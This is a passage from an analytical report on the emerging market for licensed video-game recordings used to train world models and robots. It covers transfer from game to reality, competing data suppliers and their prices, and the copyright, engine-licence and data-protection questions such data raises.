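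where v is its speed, g is 9.8 metres per second squared, and μ measures how well the tyres grip. Suppose a game sets μ at 1.0 and the real road is wet, with a μ of 0.4. At 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour, the car stops in about 20 metres in the game and 51 metres on the road. A car that relied on the game's figures would brake 31 metres too late.

This example also shows why a little real data can greatly improve a model trained on a game. If the game differs from reality only in grip, one measured stop on the real road gives the correct μ, and everything else the model has learned still applies. Errors in handling objects are harder to correct this way, because a cup, a sponge and a bag of rice differ in weight, softness and grip, and each surface the robot touches may behave differently.

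The experiments give little evidence of how large this problem is. LIBERO and Meta-World are physics simulators, so a gain on them partly shows that learning carries over from one simulated world to another. The cooking game of Li, Zhu and colleagues avoids much of the problem because the robot uses it to learn where to touch and where to move, and learns the rest from real demonstrations. It therefore matters less that the game doesn't simulate liquids and only tracks how much has moved between containers.

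Training on real footage doesn't guarantee correct physics either. Mei and colleagues report that video models still generate objects that appear from nowhere, vanish or deform in impossible ways. Game data doesn't have to be perfect to compete with ordinary video. The exact positions it records might help a model avoid some of these errors, but nobody has yet tested this on a robot.

Neither key presses nor camera footage records touch. A key press shows that a player picked something up, but not how hard to squeeze it, and many games just attach the object to the character's hand. On camera, an egg looks much the same in a gentle grip as in one that is about to crack it. The robot data therefore has to supply this information, whatever the model learned from before. Grip force mattered less in the *D2E* test, which used a cube, since a gripper can probably squeeze a cube too hard without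 spoiling the attempt.

### Different bodies and controls

A player presses keys, while a robot arm needs a movement for each joint, and none of the successful tests translates one directly into the other. Shan and colleagues use the players' inputs to train the shared parts of the model, then train it on robot movements. Li, Zhu and colleagues transfer only points and poses. The tests seem to carry over knowledge about scenes and goals, so it is less clear that the customer needs an exact record of every key press.

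Some researchers avoid the mismatch by having people control the robot's body in simulation. In *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation*, Kamat, Rashid and colleagues (2026) had five people wear virtual-reality headsets and handle virtual objects with a simulated copy of the robot's many-fingered hand, collecting 75 hours of data in one week. A model trained on this data and then on real demonstrations did better on real tasks than models trained only on the real demonstrations.

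Kamat and colleagues didn't compare their recordings with ordinary gameplay, so the experiment doesn't show how much the matching body helped. But the recordings took 75 hours of people's time, a small project even for a university. A company building robot hands may prefer to commission data like this before considering a million hours of keyboard-controlled gameplay. Makers of wheeled or four-legged robots have more to gain from existing games, because those robots' controls are closer to a player's.

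### Risky driving and the case for cars

Games match driving most closely, since many include steering, braking and traffic. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Takahashi, De Witte also argues that General Intuition sees more simulated accidents in a day than happen across the United States, and that more people are playing with steering wheels at any moment than Waymo has cars on the road. His colleague Vincent Micheli said at a conference in Helsinki that nobody can teach a real car to avoid collisions by repeatedly driving it into a wall, according to ETN.

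The difficulty is that players crash partly because crashing costs them nothing. How much this matters depends on what the model learns. An agent that imitates players will learn to drive like them, which is clearly unsuitable for a road. A world model can learn from reckless driving if recorded inputs let it separate the driver's choices from the car's response, as at the T-junction:

p(next | current) = Σ p(next | current, action) × p(action | current)

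The sum runs over the driver's possible actions, and p(action | current) describes the driver's habits. Suppose players run red lights 40% of the time and real drivers do so 0.1% of the time. A model trained on game video alone will predict that the car crosses on red 40% of the time. A model also trained on the pedal records can learn what braking and accelerating do, and a developer can then replace the players' habits with those of real drivers.

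This supports the use of recorded inputs more strongly than most experiments inside games do, because those experiments trained and tested on players who behaved alike. Recorded inputs aren't enough for a self-driving car, though. It also has to predict other drivers, and because it has no access to their pedals, its model has to learn their behavior from recordings of real traffic.

There is little direct evidence that learning from games carries over to driving. The best-known result is from 2016, when researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Intel Labs labelled the pixels in about 25,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V as road, car, person and so on. A model trained on these images plus a third of a standard set of real street images recognised road scenes better than one trained on the full real set alone. This was a good test of transfer, but it didn't test whether a model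 could decide how to drive.

The closest test to driving in *D2E* is the road section of the CANVAS navigation test. The model trained without game data succeeded in 94.4% of runs with misleading instructions and 100% with precise ones. With all the game data, it succeeded in 88.9% and 100%. The game data helped on the pavement, where success with misleading instructions rose from 40% to 73.3%. Both sections simulated a robot following a route, with far less at stake than in traffic.

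Car companies also need help with less of the problem than robot makers do, because their vehicles already record the steering, the pedals and the road on every trip. This gives them plenty of action-conditioned data for normal driving, but they lack data on crashes and near misses. Game data from the seconds before a crash could help train models to spot danger and swerve, provided the game simulates tyre grip realistically. The game is likely to get the impact itself wrong, because it mostly involves contact and bending metal.

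## What deals and rivals show about demand

AI developers may buy game data before anyone has shown that it improves a robot or a car, so evidence of demand is separate from evidence that the data works. Most of the public evidence of demand is indirect. A funding round shows that investors expect customers to appear, and an agreement with a game publisher shows that a supplier has something to sell. A first sale is better evidence, but a laboratory may buy a small batch just to test it. The most convincing evidence would be a customer that trained on the data and then ordered more, but apparently no supplier of gameplay data has named one.

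### Licensing from publishers

Worldmodeldata's closest rival is Origin Lab, a San Francisco company that licenses games from publishers, records play in them and sells the recordings to AI developers. In May 2026 it announced an $8 million seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. It also said it had exclusive partnerships with more than 20 publishers, covering more than 50 titles, and was "under contract with a leading frontier AI lab".

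Origin Lab's contract with a laboratory put it well ahead of Worldmodeldata, which had no customer contracts two months later. But Origin Lab did not name the laboratory, give the value of the contract or say whether it had delivered any data. The contract could be a long-term supply agreement or a paid trial.

The exclusivity may prevent Worldmodeldata from licensing those 50 titles. However, Origin Lab says in *Game-Depth* (2026), its description of a free dataset, that it recorded all the gameplay under non-exclusive licences. The ten games in that dataset may come from other publishers, or the exclusive agreements may cover only some uses.

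The free dataset is also a sales tool, since one of its licences lets a company test the data privately for 90 days before negotiating a commercial deal. It contains 48,615 frames, each with a matching depth image. Origin Lab used 17,799 of the frames to train a model that estimates depth from a single picture. On KITTI, a standard set of real street scenes, the model's average relative error was 19.1%, compared with 22.4% for Lotus, a public model trained on about 74,000 computer-generated images.

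Most of Lotus's training images showed interiors, so Origin Lab acknowledges that its model may have beaten Lotus because it trained on outdoor scenes, rather than because those scenes came from games. A third model, trained on large amounts of real data, had an error of only 7.5%. Origin Lab's result gives a potential customer a reason to run its own test, but it would not persuade a car company to give up real recordings.

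A third supplier, Zenos, sells data by the hour and asks each game's owner to approve the use. Zenos' *Simulation-grade game data* shows an order for 50,000 hours across 38 titles, but only as an example of how the company's software works.

Unlike General Intuition, Worldmodeldata is a neutral supplier, but Origin Lab and Zenos also sell to AI developers, so it will have to compete with them on price, choice of games or the detail of its game state.

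### The offer for Medal's clips

Medal, the source of General Intuition's game clips, has more than 17 million monthly players, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026). OpenAI reportedly offered $500 million for the data, but the company turned it down, according to Dina's *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (2026). Investors valued General Intuition at $6.2 billion in September 2026, and Takahashi reports that it has raised more than $650 million in total.

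The reported offer is the best public sign that a leading laboratory wanted gameplay on a large scale. It also allows a very rough price estimate. Dina gives Medal's volume as two billion clips a year. If the clips average ten seconds, that is about 5.6 million hours, so $500 million would work out to about $90 per hour of one year's clips. The hourly figure would be lower if the offer included older clips, future uploads or the app itself.

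Worldmodeldata probably couldn't charge nearly that much. A buyer of Medal's whole collection could have kept it from competitors, whereas a neutral supplier sells the same data to all of them. The $6.2 billion valuation is even weaker evidence of the price of data, because General Intuition has started offering its models to customers, and investors may be paying mainly for the models and the research team.

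### Adding AI customers to an existing business

Some companies already collect game data for another purpose and can offer it to AI developers at little extra cost. GRID's *Train models on the official esports dataset* advertises more than 230,000 official matches from six games, including Counter-Strike 2. GRID gets the data from game servers under agreements with publishers and tournament organisers. At GRID's stated average of 1.27 million events per match, the archive would hold about 290 billion events.

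GRID's existing market gives it an advantage over a startup. Bookmakers can use the same data to set odds and settle bets, so GRID doesn't depend on AI laboratories to survive. But most of the uses it suggests to AI developers are also about esports, such as predicting the winner of a match or detecting match-fixing. It offers data on positions and events but doesn't mention video or key presses, so a world-model developer would have to get those elsewhere and align them with GRID's records. GRID names no AI customer and gives no price.

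In August 2026, Skillprint launched Flow, a service that runs in the background of a game and converts play into measures of skill, mood and personality (Skillprint, 2026). Skillprint sells this data to AI laboratories and other organisations and gives half the revenue to the game studios. The product is very different from Worldmodeldata's. Flow records 1,200 data points per session, while Worldmodeldata, with 200 properties at 128 ticks per second, would produce more than that in a twentieth of a second. Flow's equal split still suggests what a studio might ask for, though the revenue is undisclosed and the studios' half may be small.

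Arkadium, the casual-games company, also invites AI laboratories to get in touch and gives away samples. One contains 10,000 backgammon matches with 81,420 screenshots, or about eight per match.

| Company | Where the data comes from | How it makes money | Public evidence of AI customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin Lab | More than 20 publishers | Sells data and shares revenue with publishers | One unnamed frontier laboratory |
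| Worldmodeldata | Licensors it has not named | Plans to sell to all developers | None |
| General Intuition | Medal's players | Trains and offers its own models | Keeps the data; reportedly rejected OpenAI's offer |
| GRID | Publishers and tournament organisers | Sells esports data, including for AI training | None named |
| Skillprint | Studios that add its software to their games | Sells behavioral data and pays studios half | Says it works with AI laboratories but names none |

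### What an hour of play costs

No supplier appears to publish a price for an hour of licensed gameplay. The nearest figure comes from Claru, a company that collects training data to order. In Claru's *Game-Based Data Capture for Real-World Simulation*, the company says it built its own recording software and collected more than 10,000 hours of play, with the players' inputs, for an unnamed laboratory. Two sample clips carry the label "Cost/sec: $0.004", which works out at

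$0.004 × 3,600 = $14.40 an hour,

or $14.4 million for a million hours.

Claru doesn't say whether the figure on the clips is its own cost or the customer's price, but its own cost seems more likely. In an April job advert, *Game Data Collector* (2026), Claru offers players $15 to $25 an hour to record games including Counter-Strike 2. A wage of $15 an hour is $0.0042 a second, which rounds to the figure on the clips. The customer would presumably pay more, to cover Claru's software, quality checks and profit.

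Other companies advertise similar pay. Mercor's *Gameplay Recorder* offers $12 to $14 an hour for playing Minecraft and other games with input recording, and micro1's *Gameplay Data Capture Expert* offers $10 to $15. OpenTrain AI's *PC Gameplay Data Collection and QA Specialist* (2026) offers $18, and its *AAA Gameplay Data Capture Specialist* offers $10 to $18. These rates are close to the $20 an hour that OpenAI seems to have paid for Minecraft recordings in 2022.

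For comparison, AI companies were paying creators $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished videos in early 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Google are buying YouTubers' unpublished videos*. They paid the higher prices for material such as 4K and drone footage.

| Payment | Rate per hour | Equivalent for a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Players' pay, micro1 | $10–15 | $10–15 million |
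| Players' pay, Mercor | $12–14 | $12–14 million |
| Players' pay, OpenTrain AI | $18 | $18 million |
| Players' pay, Claru | $15–25 | $15–25 million |
| "Cost" on sample clips, Claru | $14.40 | $14.4 million |
| Unpublished creator video, The Decoder | $60–240 | $60–240 million |

The last row is a poor guide to what Worldmodeldata could earn. Troveo, a firm that arranges these video sales, had paid creators just over $5 million in total. At $60 to $240 an hour, that total would buy only about 21,000 to 83,000 hours. Nothing suggests that AI companies would have paid the same rate for a million hours.

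The job adverts are better evidence of demand than any of the funding rounds, because these companies would probably not pay players unless they expected a customer to cover the cost. OpenTrain AI asks its players for video, keyboard and mouse records for every frame, signals from the game engine and annotated scenarios, which is almost the same list as Worldmodeldata's. Someone therefore probably wanted this kind of data in August 2026 and chose to commission it.

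The adverts don't show how large the market is, and several could serve the same laboratory. micro1 was hiring only five people and described the purpose as gaming analytics and development, which may not mean AI training. Claru's 10,000 hours would have cost $150,000 to $250,000 in wages at its advertised rates, a small expense for a large AI company. Worldmodeldata would need 100 orders of that size to sell a million hours.

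### Selling the same hour twice

A library has one clear advantage over commissioned recordings, since its owner can sell each hour to several customers. The supplier's margin on an hour of play is

margin = k × p × (1 − s) − c,

where k is the number of customers who buy the hour, p is the price each pays, s is the studio's share of the revenue, and c is the cost of recording and preparing the data.

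If the price is $14.40 and the studio takes half, as in Skillprint's arrangement, the supplier keeps $7.20 from each sale. If it paid players $15 an hour, it would have to sell each hour to three customers to make a profit. If it used matches that people had already played and spent only $1 an hour rendering them, one customer would be enough.

On these assumed terms, selling the whole library once would leave Worldmodeldata with $7.2 million, or about £5.4 million at the exchange rate when it announced its funding. That is less than the £7 million seed round, even before subtracting costs. Five such sales would leave about £27 million, but few customers are likely to want all one million hours.

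This calculation also shows why exclusive deals conflict with neutrality. A customer may pay more to keep data from its competitors, but the supplier then has to recover the whole cost from that one sale. Worldmodeldata's business model depends on selling to enough customers at a lower price.

### Customers with money

World-model developers could afford these prices. The chipmaker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion (Takahashi, 2026, *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2B*). Yann LeCun's AMI Labs had raised $1.03 billion in March. By September, the British startup Emulate was in talks to raise up to $700 million, according to Dina (2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*).

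Odyssey, another world-model developer, has raised $310 million, so a million hours of gameplay at $14.40 an hour would use less than 5% of that round. But Verdict quotes Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, as saying that the round provides "the compute, infrastructure, and partners" to advance its models, and he didn't mention buying data. None of these companies appears to have disclosed a purchase of gameplay.

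Lightspeed, which led Origin Lab's seed round, is also one of the firms expected to lead Emulate's. Kyle Vogt, the founder of the self-driving company Cruise, has invested in both Origin Lab and Odyssey. These investors could introduce Origin Lab to its first customers. A sale to a company that shares a backer with Origin Lab would be weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unconnected company, though a repeat order would still be encouraging.

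Google also bought a minority stake in Fenris Creations, the developer of the space game EVE Online, and Google DeepMind signed a separate research partnership with the studio, according to Ashurst, the law firm that advised on both deals. The studio's chief executive put the investment "in the millions" of dollars, according to Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online*. That money bought shares, so the figure isn't a price for data.

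DeepMind's work with game studios also suggests that a large laboratory may not need an intermediary. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) credits 11 game companies that have worked with DeepMind, covering 16 games. The research with Fenris starts in an offline copy of EVE Online, where an AI agent can act and see the results. DeepMind is therefore getting something close to the "Agent Sandbox" that Worldmodeldata wants to sell, but directly from a studio.

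### Reasons the market may not last

Customers can also get gameplay data without paying a supplier. Reka, an AI company that might have been a customer, made its own Counter-Strike dataset. The Magpie researchers, whose system turns a simple view of a game into detailed video, made their own recordings in a game engine. They released 105 hours of them in *Magpie Dataset Lite*, with synchronized video and records of what happened. Datasets this small may be enough for many developers, given how few labelled hours the Dreamer 4 experiment required.

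In the longer term, synthetic worlds could reduce demand for recorded play as training data for agents. Three former DeepMind world-model researchers founded Emulate, and one of them was a lead researcher on Genie 3, which generates an interactive environment from a written description. A developer can train an agent in such an environment and record every action automatically.

Recordings generated by a world model are less of a threat to demand for data that trains world models themselves. If Genie 3 or a similar model let a character walk through a thin wall, its recordings would teach another model the same mistake. The developer would still need an outside source, such as a game engine or real video, to correct it. But computer-controlled players can supply much of that data, so that need doesn't guarantee a market for recordings of human play.

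Even satisfied customers may not order often, because they can reuse the recordings. A laboratory that has bought 10,000 hours of a shooter has little reason to buy another 10,000 hours of the same game. Repeat sales will probably depend on new games, new kinds of data or scenarios built for a particular customer. Dan Levitt of the talent agency Wasserman, quoted by The Decoder, expected good opportunities to license creators' video for a few years, but not forever.

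Suppliers reply that the alternatives are worse than they look. GRID calls public datasets narrow and outdated, and scraped data incomplete and legally risky. It also says building a data pipeline takes years. Origin Lab argues that web scraping alone can't reproduce what a supplier can record inside a licensed game. Skillprint says data on how people think and decide can't simply be scraped or synthesised.

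Some of this is exaggerated. The free Counter-Strike datasets are from 2026, so they are not outdated, and the *D2E* project recorded 31 games in a month. But those recordings lack the game state. Getting it from that many commercial games is much harder and often requires the studio's help.

Suppliers have the best case with small robotics companies. DeepMind can persuade studios to work with it because it has a famous name, advanced models and people who used to make games. A small robotics company has none of these, and negotiating with dozens of studios would distract it from building robots. It might reasonably pay Origin Lab or Worldmodeldata for a few hundred hours of data from each of 50 games. Each order would be far smaller than a million hours, so a supplier would need many such customers.

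## What a licence for game data has to cover

A robotics company that buys game data to avoid negotiating with dozens of studios relies on its supplier to have the right permissions. According to UKTN, Worldmodeldata gets its data through formal licensing agreements rather than by scraping the web, and the agreements let both players and developers earn money from their gameplay and assets. Worldmodeldata also advertises "license-compliant extraction, anonymized assets, verifiable lineage".

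Worldmodeldata has apparently not named any publisher as a licensor, though its contracts may be confidential. A customer should read the contracts before buying, because a supplier can pass on only the rights it holds.

### Who may hold rights in one match

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a pop song to show how rights pile up. The composer, the lyricist, the performers and the producer of the recording may each hold separate rights in it. A recording of a professional Counter-Strike 2 match can involve even more people:

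| Possible rights holder | What they may control | Can a supplier avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Valve | The game's code, maps, characters and sounds, and the Source 2 engine | No |
| Outside artists and musicians | Weapon designs and music used in the game | Yes, by hiding the designs and turning off the music |
| Voice actors | Their recorded performances | Yes, by removing the sound |
| Teams and sponsors | Names and logos | Mostly, by hiding them |
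| Tournament organiser | The replay file, the broadcast and the commentary | Partly, by rendering its own video from the replay |
| Players | Their names, voices and other personal data | Partly, by removing names and voice chat |

Valve makes both Counter-Strike and its engine, so one agreement could cover most of this list. It may not cover the many weapon skins that players designed. Under Valve's *Steam Subscriber Agreement*, people who upload their work let Valve use it to run, distribute and promote Steam and its games. Training a robot doesn't clearly fall under any of those uses, although Valve may have broader rights under separate terms for each game. Reka's dataset happens to avoid the skins because it hides the player's weapon.

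Rendering first-person video from replays helps avoid infringing the tournament organiser's rights, because the video doesn't contain the commentators' voices or the observers' camerawork. PGL, which runs Counter-Strike tournaments, requires people to follow its copyright policy when they use either.

### What Valve allows

Valve licenses its games for personal, non-commercial use and bars customers from exploiting them "for any commercial purpose" unless its terms expressly allow it. The licence clauses don't mention AI training or replay files, so the general rule probably applies to both.

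In an older version of its video policy, quoted by PC Invasion, Valve encouraged people to post videos of its games but told them they couldn't "sell or license your videos to others for a payment of any kind". If the policy still contains this rule, a company needs a separate agreement with Valve to sell rendered Counter-Strike footage.

A tournament organiser probably can't supply the missing permission. Valve's standard tournament licence lets organisers record matches and distribute the recordings "for private linear viewing only", which describes a person watching a match from beginning to end. It also states that organisers may need permission from the players and the venue. A large organiser may have negotiated a broader agreement, which GRID would presumably need to license Counter-Strike 2 data for AI training.

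The more unusual parts of Worldmodeldata's product need the most permission. The properties it lists include render queues, which tell the engine what to draw next. A replay stores the events of a match, not how the engine draws them, so the company probably has to read the render queues from the running game. Valve prohibits reverse engineering without its written consent, with some exceptions, and prohibits tampering with a running game without its authorisation.

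The "Agent Sandbox" has a similar problem. Valve bans bots, scripts and other "non-human-controlled systems" from interacting with games on Steam in any manner. An AI agent practising in Counter-Strike 2 is a bot, even if it is alone on a private server. Valve lets customers run its server software on any number of computers to host multiplayer games, but this doesn't remove the ban on bots or the limits on commercial use.

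To sell one match from a PGL tournament, Worldmodeldata would need Valve's permission to copy the video and game state, sell them and let customers train commercial models on them. It might also need PGL's permission to use the replay, and it would have to handle the personal data of ten players. If it used an ordinary online match, it would have no organiser to ask, but the ten players would be strangers. If it hired ten people to play on its own server, it could settle their rights in advance. It would need Valve's permission in all three cases.

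### Why a player's consent is not enough

A player can let a company record their key presses, but can't give it rights in Valve's maps and characters. Valve also forbids customers from using their accounts to help others break the agreement, and gives commercial use by others as an example. A player who sold recordings to a data company could therefore lose their account, and the company would still have no licence from Valve.

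Other publishers set limits too. *Merit and monetisation*, a study of the policies of 30 popular games, describes players' ability to earn money from game content as a "limited, merit-based allowance". An allowance for popular streamers doesn't necessarily extend to selling thousands of hours of gameplay recordings to an AI laboratory. This could affect any company that pays people to record commercial games without an agreement with the publisher.

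### Games made with Unreal and Unity

Worldmodeldata also plans to use games built on Unreal and Unity, whose owners have rules on AI. These rules bind the studios that accepted them, so a studio may not be able to license everything in its own game.

Epic Games' *Unreal® Engine End User License Agreement* bars developers from using the "Licensed Technology" to train generative AI. That term covers the engine's code and its bundled sample content. Epic treats rendered video as a separate product, which the developer generally owns and can distribute without paying royalties, so the ban probably doesn't cover ordinary footage of an Unreal game. Epic added the explicit wording in an update but maintains in its *Unreal® Engine EULA Change Log* that it had never permitted such training, so using an older version of the engine may not avoid the ban.

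The ban covers only generative AI, which Epic defines as technology designed to create new content or help people create it. A world model that generates video fits this definition, but a model that only moves a robot's arm may not. A JEPA, which predicts representations, is harder to classify.

Epic has stricter rules for MetaHumans, its ready-made realistic human characters. Developers can't use the characters or their animation curves to build a database or to train any kind of AI. A supplier could probably sell video in which a MetaHuman walks past, but selling the character's facial movements, extracted from the engine as numbers, is much more likely to break the rule. So game state can be harder to license than the video it accompanies.

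Studios also buy trees, buildings and furniture from Epic's online marketplace. Sellers can tag these assets "NoAI", and a forum thread, *Unreal Engine Marketplace Licenses Question*, quotes a clause that keeps tagged assets out of datasets for generative AI. A studio could own its game's characters and story but have no right to license the furniture for training. Someone would have to check the origin of the assets in each game, which is slow work when the company promises hundreds of titles.

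Unity's rule is broader. Its January 2026 terms prohibited AI training on any output "generated via the use of Offerings" without prior authorisation, and "Offerings" includes the engine. Taken literally, that wording covers footage of every Unity game. Developers also had to promise not to authorise or cooperate with anyone else who did such training, so a studio that licensed its footage to Worldmodeldata could have broken its contract with Unity.

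Unity changed its terms on 30 June 2026, six days before Worldmodeldata announced its funding. The new terms still ban the use of Unity data for machine learning, according to Roboin's *Unity Terms update raises concerns over a ban on third-party AI* (2026). But a Unity representative interpreted the ban much more narrowly in the company's forum thread *New Terms of Service*, saying developers can train AI on "your stuff, but you can't on our stuff". The representative agreed that developers could make synthetic data from their own scenes, but not train on the Unity Runtime, the part of the engine that ships inside each finished game.

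This would probably allow a studio to license footage of its own scenes, but it is less clear whether it covers values that a supplier reads from the running engine. The representative also described these posts as informal and not legal guidance, so a buyer should want written authorisation from Unity.

Distributing a custom environment built in Unity may also require Unity's permission. Unity (2026) treats anyone who makes a project that is "not solely for games or entertainment" as an industry customer, and industry customers need its express authorisation to distribute the runtime. A training environment for warehouse robots would very likely count as such a project, even if it started as a game.

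### The free datasets

The free Counter-Strike datasets have the same problems, because their creators can only license the rights they have. Even the *OpenCS2* licence, the only one that allows commercial use, can't grant Valve's rights or override the tournament terms on the replays.

A university lab may be comfortable with that, but a company about to sell thousands of robots has more to lose. Paying for similar data gives the company little legal protection unless the supplier has Valve's permission.

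### Training without permission in the UK

The price of a licence also depends on what an AI developer can legally do without one. The UK government notes that copyright protects creative expression but not facts. A player's position at a given tick is a fact, while video of the map shows Valve's artwork. Game state may therefore have weaker copyright protection than video. Contracts can still restrict its use, however, and UK law separately protects databases that took significant investment.

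AI developers generally need permission to copy protected work in the UK. One exception allows data mining for non-commercial research, which doesn't help a company selling a dataset. Another allows some temporary copies, but doesn't cover a permanent library.

The government had proposed a broad exception that would let developers train on copyright works unless the owner opted out. Most respondents to its consultation rejected the proposal. In the March 2026 report required by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the government dropped the exception as its preferred option and put off any reform. In October the chair of a Commons committee wrote in *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026) that the government had not yet set out what regulatory action it would take.

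UK courts haven't settled the matter either. Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on millions of pictures, including Getty's. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself after Stability's witnesses testified that it all took place on servers outside the UK, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. The High Court therefore didn't decide whether such training would be legal in the UK.

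Getty also argued that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the UK by distributing the finished model there. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that an "article" in copyright law can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But it rejected the claim because the model didn't store copies of Getty's pictures. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's challenge in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

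The High Court's ruling makes a UK licence less valuable to a developer that can train a model abroad and then sell it in Britain. A win for Getty on appeal would make it more valuable again. Licensed data would also matter more to a government that wants sovereign AI (AI that a country can build and control itself), because UK copyright law applies to training done in the UK.

Worldmodeldata faces more legal risk than most of its customers. Any copies it makes in Cambridge, where it is based, fall under UK law. It also sells its recordings, while a developer usually keeps its training data private. According to Mondaq's *Where Are We On Copyright And AI In The UK?*, even the broad exception that the government abandoned would have covered only copying, not a dataset provider's distribution of the works. The company therefore needs licences whatever happens to the law on training.

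Games are easier to license than text. In Mondaq's *Q&A*, the lawyer Oliver Howley says that clearing rights one by one is unworkable for a large language model, which may learn from hundreds of billions of words or word fragments across the web. A game publisher can license millions of hours of play in one contract. A team of ten could realistically handle fifty such contracts, though it would be a lot of work.

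### The EU and its opt-out

EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, which courts and lawyers have interpreted to include AI training. One is for scientific research. The other is open to companies, but rights holders can opt out, and for online works they must do so in a form that software can read. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work.

A developer that wants to train on game footage in the EU has to check that it obtained the footage lawfully and that the publisher hasn't opted out. EU law also lets contracts restrict commercial data mining, but not mining by research organisations for scientific purposes. A company that accepted Valve's terms to record the game might therefore be unable to use the data-mining exception. Licensed data would remove much of this uncertainty, but it is worth less where the publisher hasn't opted out and the developer already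 has lawful access.

The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. This makes it harder to hide a large unlicensed collection, which should help suppliers with clear records. The effect on Worldmodeldata's market may be limited, because a model built to control one type of robot might not count as general-purpose.

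Japan's copyright exception lets developers use many works without permission, but the UK government says guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs excludes commercially supplied datasets. A Japanese developer might therefore be able to train on some public game videos without permission but still have to pay for Worldmodeldata's version of them.

### Fair use in the United States

US law has no exception for AI training, so developers rely on fair use. Courts judge fair use case by case, considering the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer took, and the effect on the work's market. By March 2026 rights holders had reportedly brought more than 70 copyright cases involving AI, most of which involved fair use.

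Three trial-court rulings from 2025 show how much the details matter:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the judge rejected a fair-use defence. Ross had used summaries of court decisions to train a legal search tool that competed with their owner.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle the case.
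- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the writers had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that developers would often lose if writers brought better evidence.

None of these cases involved game footage. A robot trained on Counter-Strike footage doesn't compete with the game, which would help the robot's developer in a similar case. The developer of a world model that generates a playable shooter has a stronger reason to buy a licence, because the model could compete with Counter-Strike.

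The Anthropic case also suggests that a licence has some value even if training is fair use, because it shows that the developer got its copies lawfully. A licence would also help against a claim for breach of contract, which fair use doesn't necessarily defeat.

The US Copyright Office argued in 2025 that unlicensed training is harder to defend where developers can buy a suitable licence. If courts agreed, each new supplier of licensed game data, such as Worldmodeldata or Origin Lab, would weaken the case for using game data without permission. But the judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases rejected this kind of argument, so suppliers can't count on it.

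American AI developers probably have the weakest legal reason to pay for permission, and many of Worldmodeldata's likely customers are American. The company may have to persuade them to buy by offering game state and recorded inputs, which they can't get by scraping video.

### When a licence ends or fails

An AI developer can delete a dataset when its licence expires, but can't easily remove what a model has learned from it. The contract therefore needs to let the AI developer keep using and selling any model it has already trained. It should also list the games and types of data it covers, because permission to use a publisher's video may not include the game engine's records.

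Customers will also want the supplier to promise to cover their costs if a rights holder sues. That promise protects them only to the extent that the supplier can pay. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay is more than 150 times Worldmodeldata's seed round. A large customer may therefore reasonably ask for insurance or a direct confirmation from the publisher.

### What anonymising a match can achieve

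Data protection law applies separately from copyright. In the UK and the EU, it covers any information about a person who could reasonably be identified. Valve's *Privacy Policy Agreement* lists a player's Steam ID, playtime and progress among the data Valve collects. Worldmodeldata can remove account numbers, names and voice chat from its recordings, but the recordings may still not be anonymous.

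The timing of kills shows why. A two-minute round at 64 ticks per second has 7,680 ticks, so two kills could fall on any of about

7,680² / 2 ≈ 29 million

pairs of ticks. In a collection of one million rounds, few would share the same pair by chance. A third kill raises the number of combinations to about 75 billion. Real kills tend to cluster, which reduces these figures, but rounds often have more than three. Anyone with the original replay could probably find the matching round and read the players' names from it. For professional matches, HLTV offers those replays to everyone.

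The supplier could shift the timings at random to prevent this, but exact timing is one of the main things it sells. The risk is lower for ordinary matches because fewer people have the original file. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that data with the names removed isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to restore them. A customer might therefore be able to treat such a match as anonymous even if Worldmodeldata, which may still have the names, can't.

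The way a person moves can also identify them. In 2023, researchers led by Vivek Nair at the University of California, Berkeley, identified individual players among more than 55,000 users of a virtual-reality game with 94% accuracy, using 100 seconds of head and hand movements. Mouse movements contain less information than head and hand movements, but Worldmodeldata plans to record hours of them.

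If the data isn't anonymous, the company needs a legal basis for using it. Consent is the obvious one, but it is hard to get from everyone in a team game. If each of the ten players in a match has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all ten will agree in only about 35% of matches (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Players can also withdraw consent after customers have downloaded the data. The company could instead rely on its legitimate interests, but it would have to weigh them against the players' interests and tell players what it was doing.

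Licensing is harder when players are children. Valve doesn't allow anyone under 13 to have a Steam account, but players aged 13 to 17 can have one, and some younger children presumably lie about their age. In the UK, a child can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 13, while EU countries set the age between 13 and 16. Even if a teenager can consent to data use, a contract to sell recordings may not bind them, because English law lets people under 18 escape many contracts.

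The safest approach is to use only recordings of adults whose age the company has checked. Checking age is easy with hired players but much harder with matches that strangers have already played, which are the cheapest source of a million hours of recordings.
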